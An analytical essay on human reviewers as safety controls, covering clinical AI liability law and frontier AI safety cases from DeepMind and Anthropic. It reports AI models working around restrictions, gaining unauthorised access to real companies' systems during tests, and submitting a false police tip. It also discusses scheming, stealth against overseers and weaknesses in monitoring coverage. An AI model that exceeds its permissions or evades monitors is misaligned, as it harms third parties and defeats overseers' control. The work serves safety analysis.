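The clinician who is easiest to sue won't necessarily lose. Under the *Bolam* test, from a 1957 case, doctors aren't negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts. A later case, *Bolitho*, added that the opinion must have a logical basis. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, argues that relying on a tool endorsed by a body such as NICE, which issues clinical guidance in England, is reasonable on the face of it. Clinicians still have to heed the tool's known limitations and other evidence about the patient.

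A panel of legal experts has since taken a similar view. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published a statement on liability for AI harms on 7 July 2026 (Fountain Court, 2026). According to the law firm Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), if a clinician reasonably relied on an AI output that turned out to be wrong, the defence will be that nobody breached a duty, so the claim fails. The patient could then try to sue the developer, but would face the difficulties that Lawton and colleagues describe.

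So in some cases the clinician won't absorb the liability, and the patient will be left with the loss. The hospital might still have to pay, because an NHS trust owes patients a duty of care that it can't delegate, and Clyde & Co think it is unlikely to escape liability by arguing that the tool was defective. The liability sink argument therefore seems to explain who gets sued better than it predicts who pays. Being sued is still a harm, and Lawton and colleagues add that clinicians involved in a serious error can suffer depression, anxiety or post-traumatic stress, and that many might respond to the risk by refusing to use the AI.

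### Predictions in place of a decision

Lawton and colleagues propose changing what the AI provides. In one alternative, the diabetes system predicts how each treatment would affect the patient's blood test results or risk of a heart attack, but doesn't recommend one. The clinician and patient discuss the predictions and decide together. In a more advanced version, the AI also talks to the patient. It might ask what worries them about starting insulin, then explain its advice to the clinician much as a colleague would in a team meeting.

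The clinician still makes the final decision in both versions and may be liable for it. Lawton and colleagues think clinicians would find this easier to accept because they would understand the decision and have a real part in it. They propose treating wrong information from the AI as a fault in a medical device, covered by a reformed product liability law.

This arrangement is probably fairer, but not necessarily safer. If the system overestimates the benefit of insulin for some ethnic groups, the clinician and patient will base even a thoughtful discussion on wrong numbers. Lawton and colleagues mention that most radiology AI already works in a similar way, highlighting areas of a scan and leaving the report to the radiologist. In the small experiment with brain scans, false markings of this kind misled inexperienced readers. A hospital that switched its dosing tool from recommendations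 to predictions would have to measure the clinicians' miss rate again.

### Who pays and how many people are harmed

Suppose the dosing tool makes 100,000 recommendations a year, one in 1,000 is a harmful overdose, and clinicians miss a tenth of those. Ten patients a year are harmed:

$$100{,}000 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000} \times \frac{1}{10} = 10$$

If each receives £200,000 in compensation, the total is £2 million. The hospital's contract with the manufacturer may determine who pays, but it doesn't affect any of the three numbers in the calculation. Moving the liability to the clinicians would reduce the number of injured patients only if it reduced how often the tool errs or how often clinicians miss its errors.

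Driving offers an extreme case. Lawton and colleagues report that in many Tesla collisions, Autopilot gave up control less than a second before the first impact. They think a British driver would probably be liable for such a crash, even though nobody could safely resume control in that time.

In a safety case, the same move can be hard to spot. A hazard table might list "the user remains responsible for all dosing decisions" as a control for "harmful overdose". The statement is about overdoses, it names a qualified person, and it may well be true. A busy assessor could easily take it to mean that someone checks the doses.

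One way to tell a control from a transfer of liability is to change who the sentence names. If "the clinician remains responsible for all dosing decisions" becomes "the manufacturer remains responsible for all dosing decisions", the clinician still has the same screen, information and few minutes. If the estimated number of overdoses also stays the same, the original sentence was only about liability and should earn no credit. Making the same change to "the clinician compares each dose with the latest kidney results before releasing it" would let more overdoses through, because the manufacturer has nobody on the ward to do the comparison. This sentence describes a control, and the hospital can test how well it works.

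The hospital might object that clinicians check more carefully because they know they are responsible. That could be true, but it is a claim about behaviour, so the hospital should state in the safety case what clinicians do differently and estimate how much this lowers their miss rate. It could look for the effect by giving two groups of clinicians the same seeded test, telling one group that they are personally answerable for missed errors and the other that the hospital is.

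Some arrangements can be either a control or a transfer of liability, depending on what people do. Elish describes a 2015 Tesla proposal that would have required drivers to approve each automatic lane change with the turn signal. The approval can prevent a crash if drivers check the next lane first, but otherwise it only establishes who approved the manoeuvre.

### Whether liability makes reviewers more careful

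The best objection to all this is that the threat of being sued is supposed to change behaviour. Economists often explain negligence law with a formula from the American judge Learned Hand. Someone should take a precaution if its cost is less than the expected loss it prevents:

$$B < P \times L$$

Here *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* is the probability of the harm and *L* is its size. Berz notes that the formula isn't part of English law, though English courts weigh similar factors without the arithmetic.

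Suppose a second look at each dose costs £2 of a clinician's time and would halve the number of overdoses that get through, from one in 10,000 to one in 20,000. If each overdose costs £200,000, the second look saves £10 per dose, and a clinician who expects to be liable has a reason to take it. But if the overdoses that get through come from out-of-date kidney results, and the screen doesn't show the date, a second look finds nothing and the £2 is wasted. The manufacturer could perhaps add the date for £50,000, or 50p per dose over the first year. In that case, making the clinician liable gives the incentive to someone who can't change the screen.

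Liability can push clinicians to check an AI's outputs, but it can also give them a reason to let a doubtful output stand, as Sterz and colleagues feared accountable reviewers would do. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* lists the Taskforce's examples of possible negligence, which include failing to verify an AI's outputs and failing to adopt tools that have become standard practice. Berz argues that a clinician who follows an endorsed tool will ordinarily have good evidence of acting reasonably, while one who departs from it will have to explain why.

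Liability does give doctors a reason to make some checks. According to Berz, they may be liable if they use a tool outside its intended scope, or ignore a display that contradicts the tool's own prediction. Clyde & Co advise clinicians who use chatbots to record why they used the tool, what they asked it, how they applied the answer to the patient and why they agreed with it. Having to write down a reason may make some clinicians notice that they don't have one. But the record is mainly for defending the decision later, and writing it takes time that could go to reading the next case.

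Liability could also make reviewers worse at their job. In March 2025, researchers at Johns Hopkins and the University of Texas at Austin published a viewpoint in *JAMA Health Forum* about doctors who use AI. Medical Economics' *Are physicians at fault for AI errors?* (2025) summarises their argument that doctors are in a "no-win" position, expected to rely on tools they may not understand while remaining fully accountable for the outcome. The researchers warn that this could increase burnout and medical errors. One of them, Christopher Myers, compared it to expecting pilots to design their aircraft while flying them. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025) quotes him calling the burden "immense, almost superhuman".

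The viewpoint recommends that hospitals train doctors and give them feedback so they learn when to trust a tool, and that lawmakers clarify who is responsible when it fails. Feedback seems especially useful, since a clinician who never hears which approved doses were wrong can't learn from them. The viewpoint makes it plausible that liability makes reviewers miss more errors by causing stress and exhaustion, but a safety case would need measurements of how many more.

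Liability probably makes some reviewers more careful. It works best when the reviewer has the information and time to find an error, and when catching it is legally safer than letting it through. A hospital can't assume that both conditions hold for its clinicians.

### Answering for tools one doesn't understand

Doctors already answer for decisions based on equipment they can't explain. Few could explain how an MRI scanner works, and Lawton and colleagues acknowledge that automated analysis of heart traces is similarly opaque to the clinicians who use it. If opacity alone made liability unfair, it would be unfair to hold doctors liable in much of modern medicine.

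This is a good reply to the second premise of the liability sink argument. Doctors need to know when a tool is reliable more than they need to know how it works, and Berz likewise says that clinicians can't reasonably be expected to assess a complex system's architecture. Berz wants regulators and professional bodies to validate the tool first, and would require enough explanation of each output for a clinician to question it in medical terms.

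But the comparison doesn't support counting the clinician as a safeguard. Laboratories check their own equipment, and hospitals don't normally rely on ward doctors to notice a miscalibrated machine, though doctors occasionally catch an absurd result. If clinicians are to use an AI tool as they use a blood test, the safety case should likewise require the tool to be accurate enough without them.

Another objection is that somebody has to be answerable when a patient is harmed, and an AI system can't be. Elish agrees that it is reasonable to hold humans accountable, because machines can't answer to society in the same way. The Taskforce also concluded that AI has no legal personality in English law and can't be liable. Neither point is a reason to single out the clinician. Elish observes that "human error" usually means the operator's error, even though designers are human too. The hospital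 that bought the tool, the managers who set the workload and the company that trained the model can all answer for their own part.

### Product liability since 2024

When Lawton and colleagues called for reform in the UK, the EU had proposed new product liability rules but not yet adopted them. It adopted them on 23 October 2024 as *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). According to a European Parliament summary, the directive extends the definition of a product to include software. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it applies to products that go on the market or into service from that date.

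According to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), the directive also lets courts presume a defect, or that the defect caused the harm, when technical complexity makes either excessively hard to prove, as it can with opaque software. They can order companies to present evidence in an understandable form. A manufacturer might therefore have to explain to a judge why its safety case assumed, without evidence, that clinicians would catch its tool's errors.

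These changes weaken the fourth premise of the liability sink argument in the EU, because they make it easier to hold the developer liable. How soon patients benefit will vary by country. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had completed the process. Another 12 countries had draft laws, seven had taken initial steps, and five had made no known public progress. Manufacturers in most countries can still defend themselves by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time.

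The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. The directive might not have helped clinicians much anyway because, as Berz notes, its drafters saw no special difficulties in cases where a person acts on an AI's advice. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new AI liability law, and centre-right members replied that Europe needs less regulation (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

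The Taskforce's statement clarifies existing law in England and Wales but doesn't change it or bind courts. According to the law firm Mills & Reeve, the Taskforce thinks strict liability, which doesn't require proof of fault, is unlikely to apply to most professional AI tools. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that the Taskforce also expects developers to be liable more often as their systems need less human input. That is sensible if the humans are effective, but it may give developers a reason to keep a nominal reviewer. A reviewer who approves every dose without checking it doesn't protect patients, but their presence could help a developer argue that the system wasn't acting on its own.

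Larger changes may follow. The Law Commission's *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) described the 1987 Act as "no longer fit for purpose", partly because of AI. On 8 October 2026 the Commission, which advises on law reform, opened a consultation that runs until 14 January 2027. The project's web page, *Product liability*, lists provisional proposals to cover software and AI systems however they are supplied, and to let courts presume a defect in cases exceptionally difficult to prove. The final report is due in late 2027, and Parliament would then have to act on it before the law changed.

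Northern Ireland has to implement the EU directive by the same deadline as the member states, according to the law firm CMS's *Transposition Time*. A patient in Belfast could therefore soon have a claim against the maker of a dosing tool when a patient in Leeds would not, even if the tool and the clinicians checking it posed the same risk to both.

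## What frontier AI safety cases assume about human oversight

AI developers also rely on reviewers, many of them their own employees. Engineers at a large AI company use its newest models to write code and run experiments, sometimes before public release. The company may argue that this is safe partly because employees would notice if a model did something harmful. The possible harms are much larger than one patient's overdose, so a developer can't risk a few of them to measure how many its reviewers stop.

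### How developers took up safety cases

In 2024 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, made safety cases part of its research agenda. That October, Buhl and colleagues published *Safety cases for frontier AI*, which applied the established idea of a safety case to decisions about deploying AI. Feakins and colleagues quote them as acknowledging that there was "still little clarity" about what such a case would look like. Clymer and colleagues proposed a framework that the institute's researchers then used to sketch trial arguments, for example that a model is incapable of serious cyberattacks.

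Google DeepMind and Anthropic have since included safety cases in their safety policies. DeepMind has published a safety case as a tree of claims. Anthropic publishes risk reports, in which it argues for a conclusion about how much risk its models pose.

An inability argument is the claim that a model lacks the skills to cause a particular harm. A control argument is the claim that safeguards would stop the model even if it had those skills and tried. Both can depend on human reviewers in practice, though in principle only a control argument has to include them. An inability argument can depend on reviewers because a model needs more skill to cause harm when the people watching it are better at their job.

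### The step that relies on people

DeepMind's safety case appeared in a 2025 paper by Phuong and colleagues, *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. It covers the use of a model called Gemini 2.5 Pro inside the company. The danger it addresses is scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developers didn't intend. As the external review *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* sets it out, the argument is roughly this:

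1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both basic situational awareness and stealth as good as that of the most capable humans.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.
3. Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore could not cause severe harm, even if it were misaligned.

Situational awareness means knowing facts about itself and its deployment, and being able to use them. Stealth means acting without overseers noticing.

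Line 2 relies on capability tests. DeepMind gave its models five tests of stealth and 11 of situational awareness, and concluded from the models' poor results that they couldn't scheme effectively.

In Line 1, DeepMind argues that a model would need top human-level stealth to sabotage the company, because oversight of employees has historically stopped all but the most skilled from doing so. If the company oversees the model about as well as it oversees employees, a model with less stealth would presumably get caught. The premise appears in DeepMind's diagram as "Humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm".

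Stephen Barrett and fellow reviewers, who wrote the external review, identify three assumptions behind this:

- Ordinary oversight has been good enough to prevent severe harm by employees.
- Companies will oversee AI agents at least as closely as they oversee employees.
- AI systems resemble people closely enough for the comparison to hold.

The capability tests don't support any of these assumptions. Poor results on every stealth test would show that Gemini is bad at hiding, but not how good it would have to be to escape the staff's notice. DeepMind assumes that its staff's miss rate is close to zero for anything short of expert sabotage, but it has no test like the dosing hospital's planted errors to support this.

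In principle, DeepMind could do without the claim about stealth, because according to line 1, a model with no situational awareness couldn't scheme, however stealthy it was. But Barrett and colleagues found only weak support for the claim that Gemini lacks the situational awareness that would matter in real use. Nine of the 11 tests were variations on one problem, in which the model had to realise that it couldn't finish a task without changing a configuration file. A model in real use might also get the information it lacks from its instructions, its tools or its records of earlier sessions. The safety case therefore still depends heavily on the oversight premise.

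### How the external review worked

The review team had six members, who each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or about four person-months in total. They used Assurance 2.0, a method that Bloomfield, who co-wrote the paper, developed with Rushby. Each member first read the safety case alone and wrote down doubts, so that they wouldn't just adopt one another's views. The team then checked the scope and logic of the argument, looked for ways the model could cause harm, and searched for evidence against DeepMind's claims.

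They set out to show that the system was unsafe. This is a good way to counter a developer's bias towards its own product, though it makes the result closer to a one-sided argument than a balanced assessment. DeepMind clarified its main claim before the project began and had the chance to comment on a draft, but was otherwise hardly involved.

Because DeepMind hadn't described the whole system, the reviewers wrote their own description, which lists 11 components, including the language model, its memory, its tools, the software that monitors it and the people around it. DeepMind's tests covered only the language model. The reviewers also separate three human roles: setting the task, examining outputs or alerts, and blocking an action or shutting the system down. If a safety case doesn't specify who has these roles, readers can't estimate how much of the system's activity people review, how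 often they notice problems or whether they can stop them.

The reviewers borrowed three factors that carmakers use to decide how rigorous the safety case should be. Severity was high by definition. Exposure could be high too, because DeepMind didn't specify whether "internal deployment" meant its own staff or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. Controllability was uncertain. The reviewers point out that DeepMind is concerned about covert behaviour, which by definition would be hard for people to control.

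Some routes to harm that safety cases describe don't require scheming. In one, an engineer lets a coding agent change the settings of an important service. The agent gives a plausible summary, the automated checks pass, and a colleague approves the change without realising that it makes an outage much more likely. Tests of stealth and situational awareness don't detect this risk, since the agent hasn't hidden anything. The only protection is a reviewer who understands the change, as in any company that reviews AI-written code.

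### The case against relying on oversight

Barrett and colleagues wrote three counter-cases, which are arguments that DeepMind has not established its conclusion. They don't claim that severe harm will occur. One counter-case, "Unjustified reliance on human oversight", has five grounds.

DeepMind doesn't describe how human oversight would work, including who reviews what, who can approve or block an action, how quickly they can intervene, and how they would shut the model down. It also doesn't specify what tasks the model does, what tools it has, or how many copies run at once. This seems to me the hardest objection to answer, because nobody can test a control without a description of it.

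**The human baseline lacks evidence.** DeepMind's diagram cites "threat modelling and examples" to support its premise, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph of reasoning in the paper. They add historical cases in which ordinary oversight failed.

AI systems differ from employees. They can act faster and on a larger scale, and they can produce more than people can realistically read. Copies of one model may all fail in the same way. A model could also be so good at one skill, such as programming, that reviewers can't follow its work.

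**Real oversight will probably be weaker than DeepMind assumes.** Companies save money by reviewing less, the number of reviewers is unlikely to keep up with the volume of output, and people grow to trust a system that usually works. The software company that He and colleagues studied fits this prediction, though the share of code changes it later had to undo didn't increase.

Reviewers fail in predictable ways. The paper lists automation bias, alert fatigue, time pressure, manipulation, and mistaken beliefs about what an agent can access. It also cites one of DeepMind's own tests, in which models swayed people's decisions undetected 35% to 56% of the time.

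That last result is the only experimental evidence in the counter-case. Elsewhere in the review, Barrett and colleagues call the same test weak evidence about stealth, because the models might have succeeded through persuasiveness or because the people were in a hurry. The explanation hardly matters for judging human oversight, because either way people made the decision the model was steering them towards without noticing. But the test was artificial, so its result can't be used as a miss rate for DeepMind's staff.

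The reviewers add that oversight may get worse over time. If a company uses AI to write the software that monitors later AI systems, the monitoring is no longer independent of the systems it monitors. Chemical engineers would object for the same reason to an alarm that shares a sensor with the system it protects.

### Whether history refutes the premise

The reviewers offer three historical cases. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows systems and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012 faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. The third case is Société Générale, for which the paper gives no details. The French bank lost about €4.9 billion in 2008 after a trader, Jérôme Kerviel, took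 and concealed enormous unauthorised positions.

DeepMind's premise is that people under ordinary oversight "cannot" cause severe harm, so a single counterexample is enough to refute it. DeepMind didn't define severe harm precisely, but the reviewers used a threshold of $1 billion in losses, 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident. The CrowdStrike outage and Société Générale's loss both exceed that threshold. Knight Capital lost less than $500 million, so under the reviewers' definition it isn't a counterexample.

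DeepMind presumably meant only that an employee who set out to cause severe harm would need exceptional stealth to succeed. The CrowdStrike and Knight Capital failures were accidents, so they don't test this claim directly. They are still relevant, since a reviewer who approves a dangerous change because it looks routine would probably approve the same change from a saboteur. Kerviel's case is closer because he was a fairly junior trader who deliberately hid what he was doing, though he seems to have been trying to make money, not to damage the bank.

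So the cases refute the premise as DeepMind wrote it and make the narrower version doubtful. They don't show how often oversight fails, because the reviewers chose cases where it had failed, and nobody has counted the dangerous changes that colleagues caught at the same companies. Three failures in 16 years could mean a very low miss rate or a fairly high one. The premise that ordinary oversight usually works could well be true, but it would support only the conclusion that severe harm is unlikely, and DeepMind would then need to estimate how unlikely.

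### What can be said for DeepMind

DeepMind raised several of these problems itself. According to Barrett and colleagues, it acknowledged that a model might have superhuman skills in some area, act faster than people, or have more opportunities to cause harm than an employee would. It also acknowledged that oversight of AI could be weaker than oversight of people, either because there is so much AI-written code to review or because strong oversight costs too much. It still expected the safety case to hold in the near future, including for the model's immediate successors within four months. The reviewers object that DeepMind neither estimated the remaining risk nor explained why it was acceptable.

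It is also unclear whether DeepMind based any decision on the argument. The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cites it, but the company's safety framework describes its approach to misalignment as exploratory. Barrett and colleagues judged the case by the standards for a real deployment decision, which may be too strict for a research paper. Their criticism was possible only because DeepMind published its reasoning, and they also praise the case as unusually explicit about its structure and weaknesses.

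There is a further point in DeepMind's favour. Copies of a model may share the same flaw, but a company that catches one copy can withdraw them all. Suppose reviewers catch 95% of sabotage attempts and the company withdraws the model after the first one it catches. Everything then depends on the model's first attempt, which has a 5% chance of getting through. If reviewers instead treat each attempt as an ordinary bug and the model carries on, the chance that at least one of 50 independent attempts succeeds is

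$$1 - 0.95^{50} \approx 0.92$$

The reviewers are equally observant in both cases, so a company could gain a great deal by deciding in advance what its staff should do when they find something suspicious. But staff will probably respond to an attempt that looks like an honest mistake as they would to a real one, and DeepMind's safety case doesn't explain how they would tell the difference.

Barrett and colleagues suggest two fixes. DeepMind could limit its claim to a particular setting with named oversight mechanisms, and treat the safety case as invalid wherever those aren't in place. It could also provide evidence of how well reviewers and monitoring software perform under realistic conditions, including when a system tries to deceive them, and show that the layers of oversight are independent.

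### What Anthropic credits to human review

Anthropic's reports also rely on people, but in a different place. Anthropic (2025) is a pilot report on the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by its model Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's policy didn't yet require such an assessment for that model, so the pilot was partly practice. A similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, concluded that the model posed no significant sabotage risk, Anthropic's term for the risk of autonomous actions that contribute to a later catastrophe.

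DeepMind argued that its model lacked the ability to scheme. The sabotage section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), also from February, starts with the model's goals instead. Anthropic first argues from its experience with earlier models and its training methods that dangerous goals are unlikely, then presents tests of the model's behavior. If the model has no dangerous goals, the argument depends less on anyone's ability to catch harmful behavior.

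The report on Opus 4.6 lists employees who notice odd behaviour in the course of their work as a safeguard, alongside monitoring of proposed code changes, security monitoring, and automated monitoring of Claude Code after the fact. The newsletter savvymonk reports that the automated monitoring covered at least 10% of prompts for most employees and produced about 10,000 positives a week. It also reports that Anthropic acknowledged putting only modest effort into evaluating whether employees' reports of bad behaviour are reliable, and that it hadn't tested the monitoring system end to end.

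Informal noticing by staff is probably the safeguard that most deserves testing. Hundreds of people who use a model every day may well spot a strange habit that no evaluation covers. But they are focused on their own work, and they see only the behaviour that turns up in their tasks. Anthropic could plant a few examples of bad behaviour in ordinary work and count how many staff report.

According to the technology blog ai.rud.is (2026), further company figures available by August showed that one monitor covered roughly half of the text the company's agents processed. A second automated stage removed false alarms and passed about 50 trajectories (records of an agent's steps on a task) to researchers each week. People can read that many carefully, but software makes nearly all the decisions about what they see.

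Suppose the monitor sees half of all harmful trajectories, the automated stages pass on 80% of those, and the researchers recognise 90% of the ones they receive. The half is loosely based on Anthropic's coverage and the other figures are invented. The share of harmful trajectories that someone recognises is

$$0.5 \times 0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.36$$

That gives a risk reduction factor of about 1.6. If the researchers never missed anything, the factor would rise only to about 1.7. Anthropic would gain far more by extending the monitoring than by training the researchers. The 1.6 figure is too high if the researchers read the trajectories days later, when the harm may already have happened.

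Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) on a model called Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic clarified that adversarial testers had attacked one key component of its monitoring system, not the full system. Similarly, a hospital that tested whether clinicians spot bad doses, but not whether they open every record, would have tested only part of its oversight.

In the August report, Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes the report's disclosure that the company had left those filters off for contractors for 11 months. Although the filters are software, the lapse shows how long a safeguard can be missing at a company that takes safeguards seriously, and human reviewers' failure to read alerts might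 go unnoticed for just as long.

### What outside reviewers made of it

METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of these reports and has seen material that Anthropic withheld from the public. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible.

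METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covered Claude Opus 4.6. METR thought Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly, but that more analysis would have improved some parts. METR reviewed the 11 February version, and the exchange led to a revised version, which METR received on 3 March. It expected Anthropic to update the public report to match.

METR was more critical in May, in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic had argued in its February *Risk Report* that there was very little risk of catastrophe from a model automating research and development, but the reviewers didn't think the report adequately supported that conclusion. This is an undercutting defeater, meaning that the risk might still be very low, but Anthropic hadn't shown it. Again, METR expected the company to revise the public version.

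Outside review is most useful for oversight when the reviewer can test the safeguards as well as read about them. In a June progress report, METR (2026) describes how one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors agents. The researcher found weaknesses but judged that they would be very hard for current models to exploit. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a wider pilot, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, that assessed the risks from AI agents the four companies use internally.

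External review of risk reports is not yet routine. The blogger Zvi (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had not requested an external review of the August report, though it has the authority to do so. That report raised the company's estimate of the risk, so it would have been a good one to review.

### How long a later audit takes

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was doing an exercise that involved inventing example tasks and carrying them out on randomly chosen web pages. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, it filled in a form, indicating that it might have information about a case. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police didn't know about this until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They found the tip in their records, marked as spam, and confirmed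 that nobody had forwarded it to officers.

Anthropic took more than two months to discover what had happened, according to Ava Mitchell's *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Anthropic made the case public, along with others, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Some of the other cases also involved government websites, and in several, Claude worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact.

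Chemical engineers would compare the time an operator needs with the time available. Here the time available ended when a detective might have acted on the tip, perhaps within days, so an audit that takes more than two months can't be counted as a safeguard against that harm. The police website's spam handling seems to have protected the police, but Anthropic neither designed nor tested it and so couldn't count it as one of its own safeguards.

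An audit can still prevent later incidents, and Anthropic says it is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. But the slower the audit, the fewer incidents it prevents. If an agent submitted one false report a week, it would submit 11 or 12 during an 81-day delay before anyone corrected the cause.

More serious incidents took even longer to find. Claude models gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems four times during cybersecurity tests, because a setup mistake had left the models connected to the internet. Anthropic disclosed three of these incidents in July after searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search had missed some transcripts, and Anthropic did not find the fourth incident, from January, until August, while it was gathering material for METR.

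Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million of them for a closer look, which Claude also carried out. Human review would have been impractical, since reading the flagged transcripts at three minutes each would have taken 460,000 hours. But a model checking transcripts of related models may not be an independent check. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious, which is reassuring about obvious cases but less so about any that Claude would tend to overlook.

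The runs took about 10 to 34 hours of active work. Unlike the driver of the Uber test car, a person watching live would probably have had plenty of time to step in, but nobody noticed soon enough.

Anthropic has since added a faster safeguard. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes software that detects in real time when a model tries to break out of a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. The software blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. This is better than a later audit, but the software now prevents the harm, while the person investigates and may stop the next attempt. A safety case that credited both with blocking the same action would count one safeguard twice.

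### The practice that other industries already have

Feakins and colleagues see a deeper problem than a few unsupported premises. They think researchers who write safety cases for frontier AI have borrowed the name from older industries but left out much of the practice. Their main example is timing. Many frontier safety cases are written once a model is ready, and the argument for release is that the developer has tested it and found no serious problem. By contrast, aircraft engines are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout their development, and test flights are only part of the evidence.

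The same fault is easy to see in arguments about reviewers. If a developer considers human oversight only at release, it has to accept the existing model, volume of output and number of reviewers. Starting earlier lets it design an agent to work in steps that a person can check, or decide not to use the agent for work that nobody has time to review.

Feakins and colleagues also criticise the structure of some of these arguments. One template attaches evidence directly to the claim that a system posed no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, without explaining why the evidence supports it. Barrett and colleagues found the same gap in DeepMind's case. The gap is particularly harmful in arguments about human oversight, because the evidence often shows that a review took place, while the claim is that the review prevents harm.

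Researchers also disagree about how much the organisation around the model matters. In their work on open problems for AI safety cases, Hilton and colleagues implied that arguments about a company's organisation and training culture matter only for less capable systems. Feakins and colleagues suggest instead that safety may depend more on the organisation as systems become more capable and opaque. They are surely right about human oversight, because testing the model cannot reveal whether reviewers have enough time or whether managers support them when they delay a product.

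Feakins and colleagues' broadest argument is less convincing, because some safety case techniques clearly carry over from other industries to AI, including explicit claims, defeaters and outside review. Buhl and Clymer justified safety cases for AI partly by pointing to their use in those industries, and Feakins and colleagues are right that this justification would fail if no relevant techniques carried over. Anthropic now publishes risk reports every three to six months, which is closer than a single argument at release to the continuous practice that Feakins and colleagues want.

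Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has a different criticism, that safety cases make people reason worse and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that the purpose of a safety case is to collect evidence about risk throughout development. Greenblatt's worry still applies when a developer settles on the conclusion first and then looks for support, as happened with the Nimrod safety case.

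A fixed schedule of reports can miss changes in oversight that happen between them. Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers name the events that should trigger a fresh assessment, such as a model update, a jump in capability or a wider deployment. Changes affecting the reviewers should also trigger one. If a team's agents start producing twice as much code and the team hires nobody, a safety argument that relied on the team's reviews in the spring may be wrong by the summer, even though the model hasn't changed.

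## Turning assumed oversight into a measured claim

DeepMind's safety case relied on an untested premise about how well people supervise AI. Four months after reviewing it, two of the reviewers helped to draft a more testable argument for RobotCorp, an imaginary customer of the same model. RobotCorp is the worked example in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026), which is mainly about how decision-makers can show that they understand a safety case.

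### The robotics company's claim

RobotCorp makes robots that work beside people in places like car factories and biology labs. Its chief executive wants engineers to use a coding agent built on Gemini 2.5 to write robot software faster. Four people spent 12 weeks on the safety case, playing the expert who writes it and the manager who has to decide.

The team first tried to reuse DeepMind's safety case, much as a carmaker uses a supplier's safety documents for a brake, but it fit poorly. The case assumed DeepMind's own oversight arrangements, and a customer who buys the model doesn't get DeepMind's staff. It also addressed much larger harms, which the reviewers took to start at about $1 billion, whereas RobotCorp can't accept a loss above $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty. The team recommends that AI developers give customers a safety case for the model itself, including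 the conditions under which it holds, as suppliers do in other industries.

RobotCorp's main claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. The harm can occur at any time in the life of the products, so a robot that kills someone years later because of this quarter's code would count. The team divided the 1 in 10,000 among human malice, the agent's mistakes and the agent's scheming, in that order:

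$$\frac{1}{20{,}000} + \frac{1}{40{,}000} + \frac{1}{40{,}000} = \frac{1}{10{,}000}$$

It left malice and mistakes to separate safety cases and worked only on scheming.

The team acknowledges two gaps in these figures. The 1 in 10,000 has no derivation, which the team lists as an open defeater. The team also hasn't yet divided the share for scheming between the two routes by which scheming could cause harm, which are the code in the robots and the agent's direct actions on company systems such as finance. The draft allows 1 in 40,000 for the robot code alone, which uses up the whole share.

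Three lines of argument support the claim about robot code:

- The agent lacks the ability to scheme. This comes from DeepMind's case, and the team expects to drop it.
- Checks on the code stop harmful changes before they become part of the product.
- Physical safeguards on the robot prevent harm even if bad code gets through. They include output limits that the agent's code can't override, and safety monitoring that doesn't depend on software.

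The team couldn't support a conclusion that the agent is safe to use, so it changed the question to whether RobotCorp should pay for the safeguards and the evidence, and left the deployment decision for later.

### An assumption that no result could contradict

RobotCorp's case had taken from DeepMind the assumption that oversight works as well on AI as on employees. The team withdrew the assumption because it contained nothing measurable. If RobotCorp had found that its reviewers missed three in ten of the agent's harmful changes, that would not have refuted the assumption, because nobody had stated how many harmful changes reviewers miss from human colleagues, or how many would be too many. As the team put it, "An argument that cannot fail isn't helping the case". The assumption stays in the document, marked as withdrawn, so later readers can see what changed.

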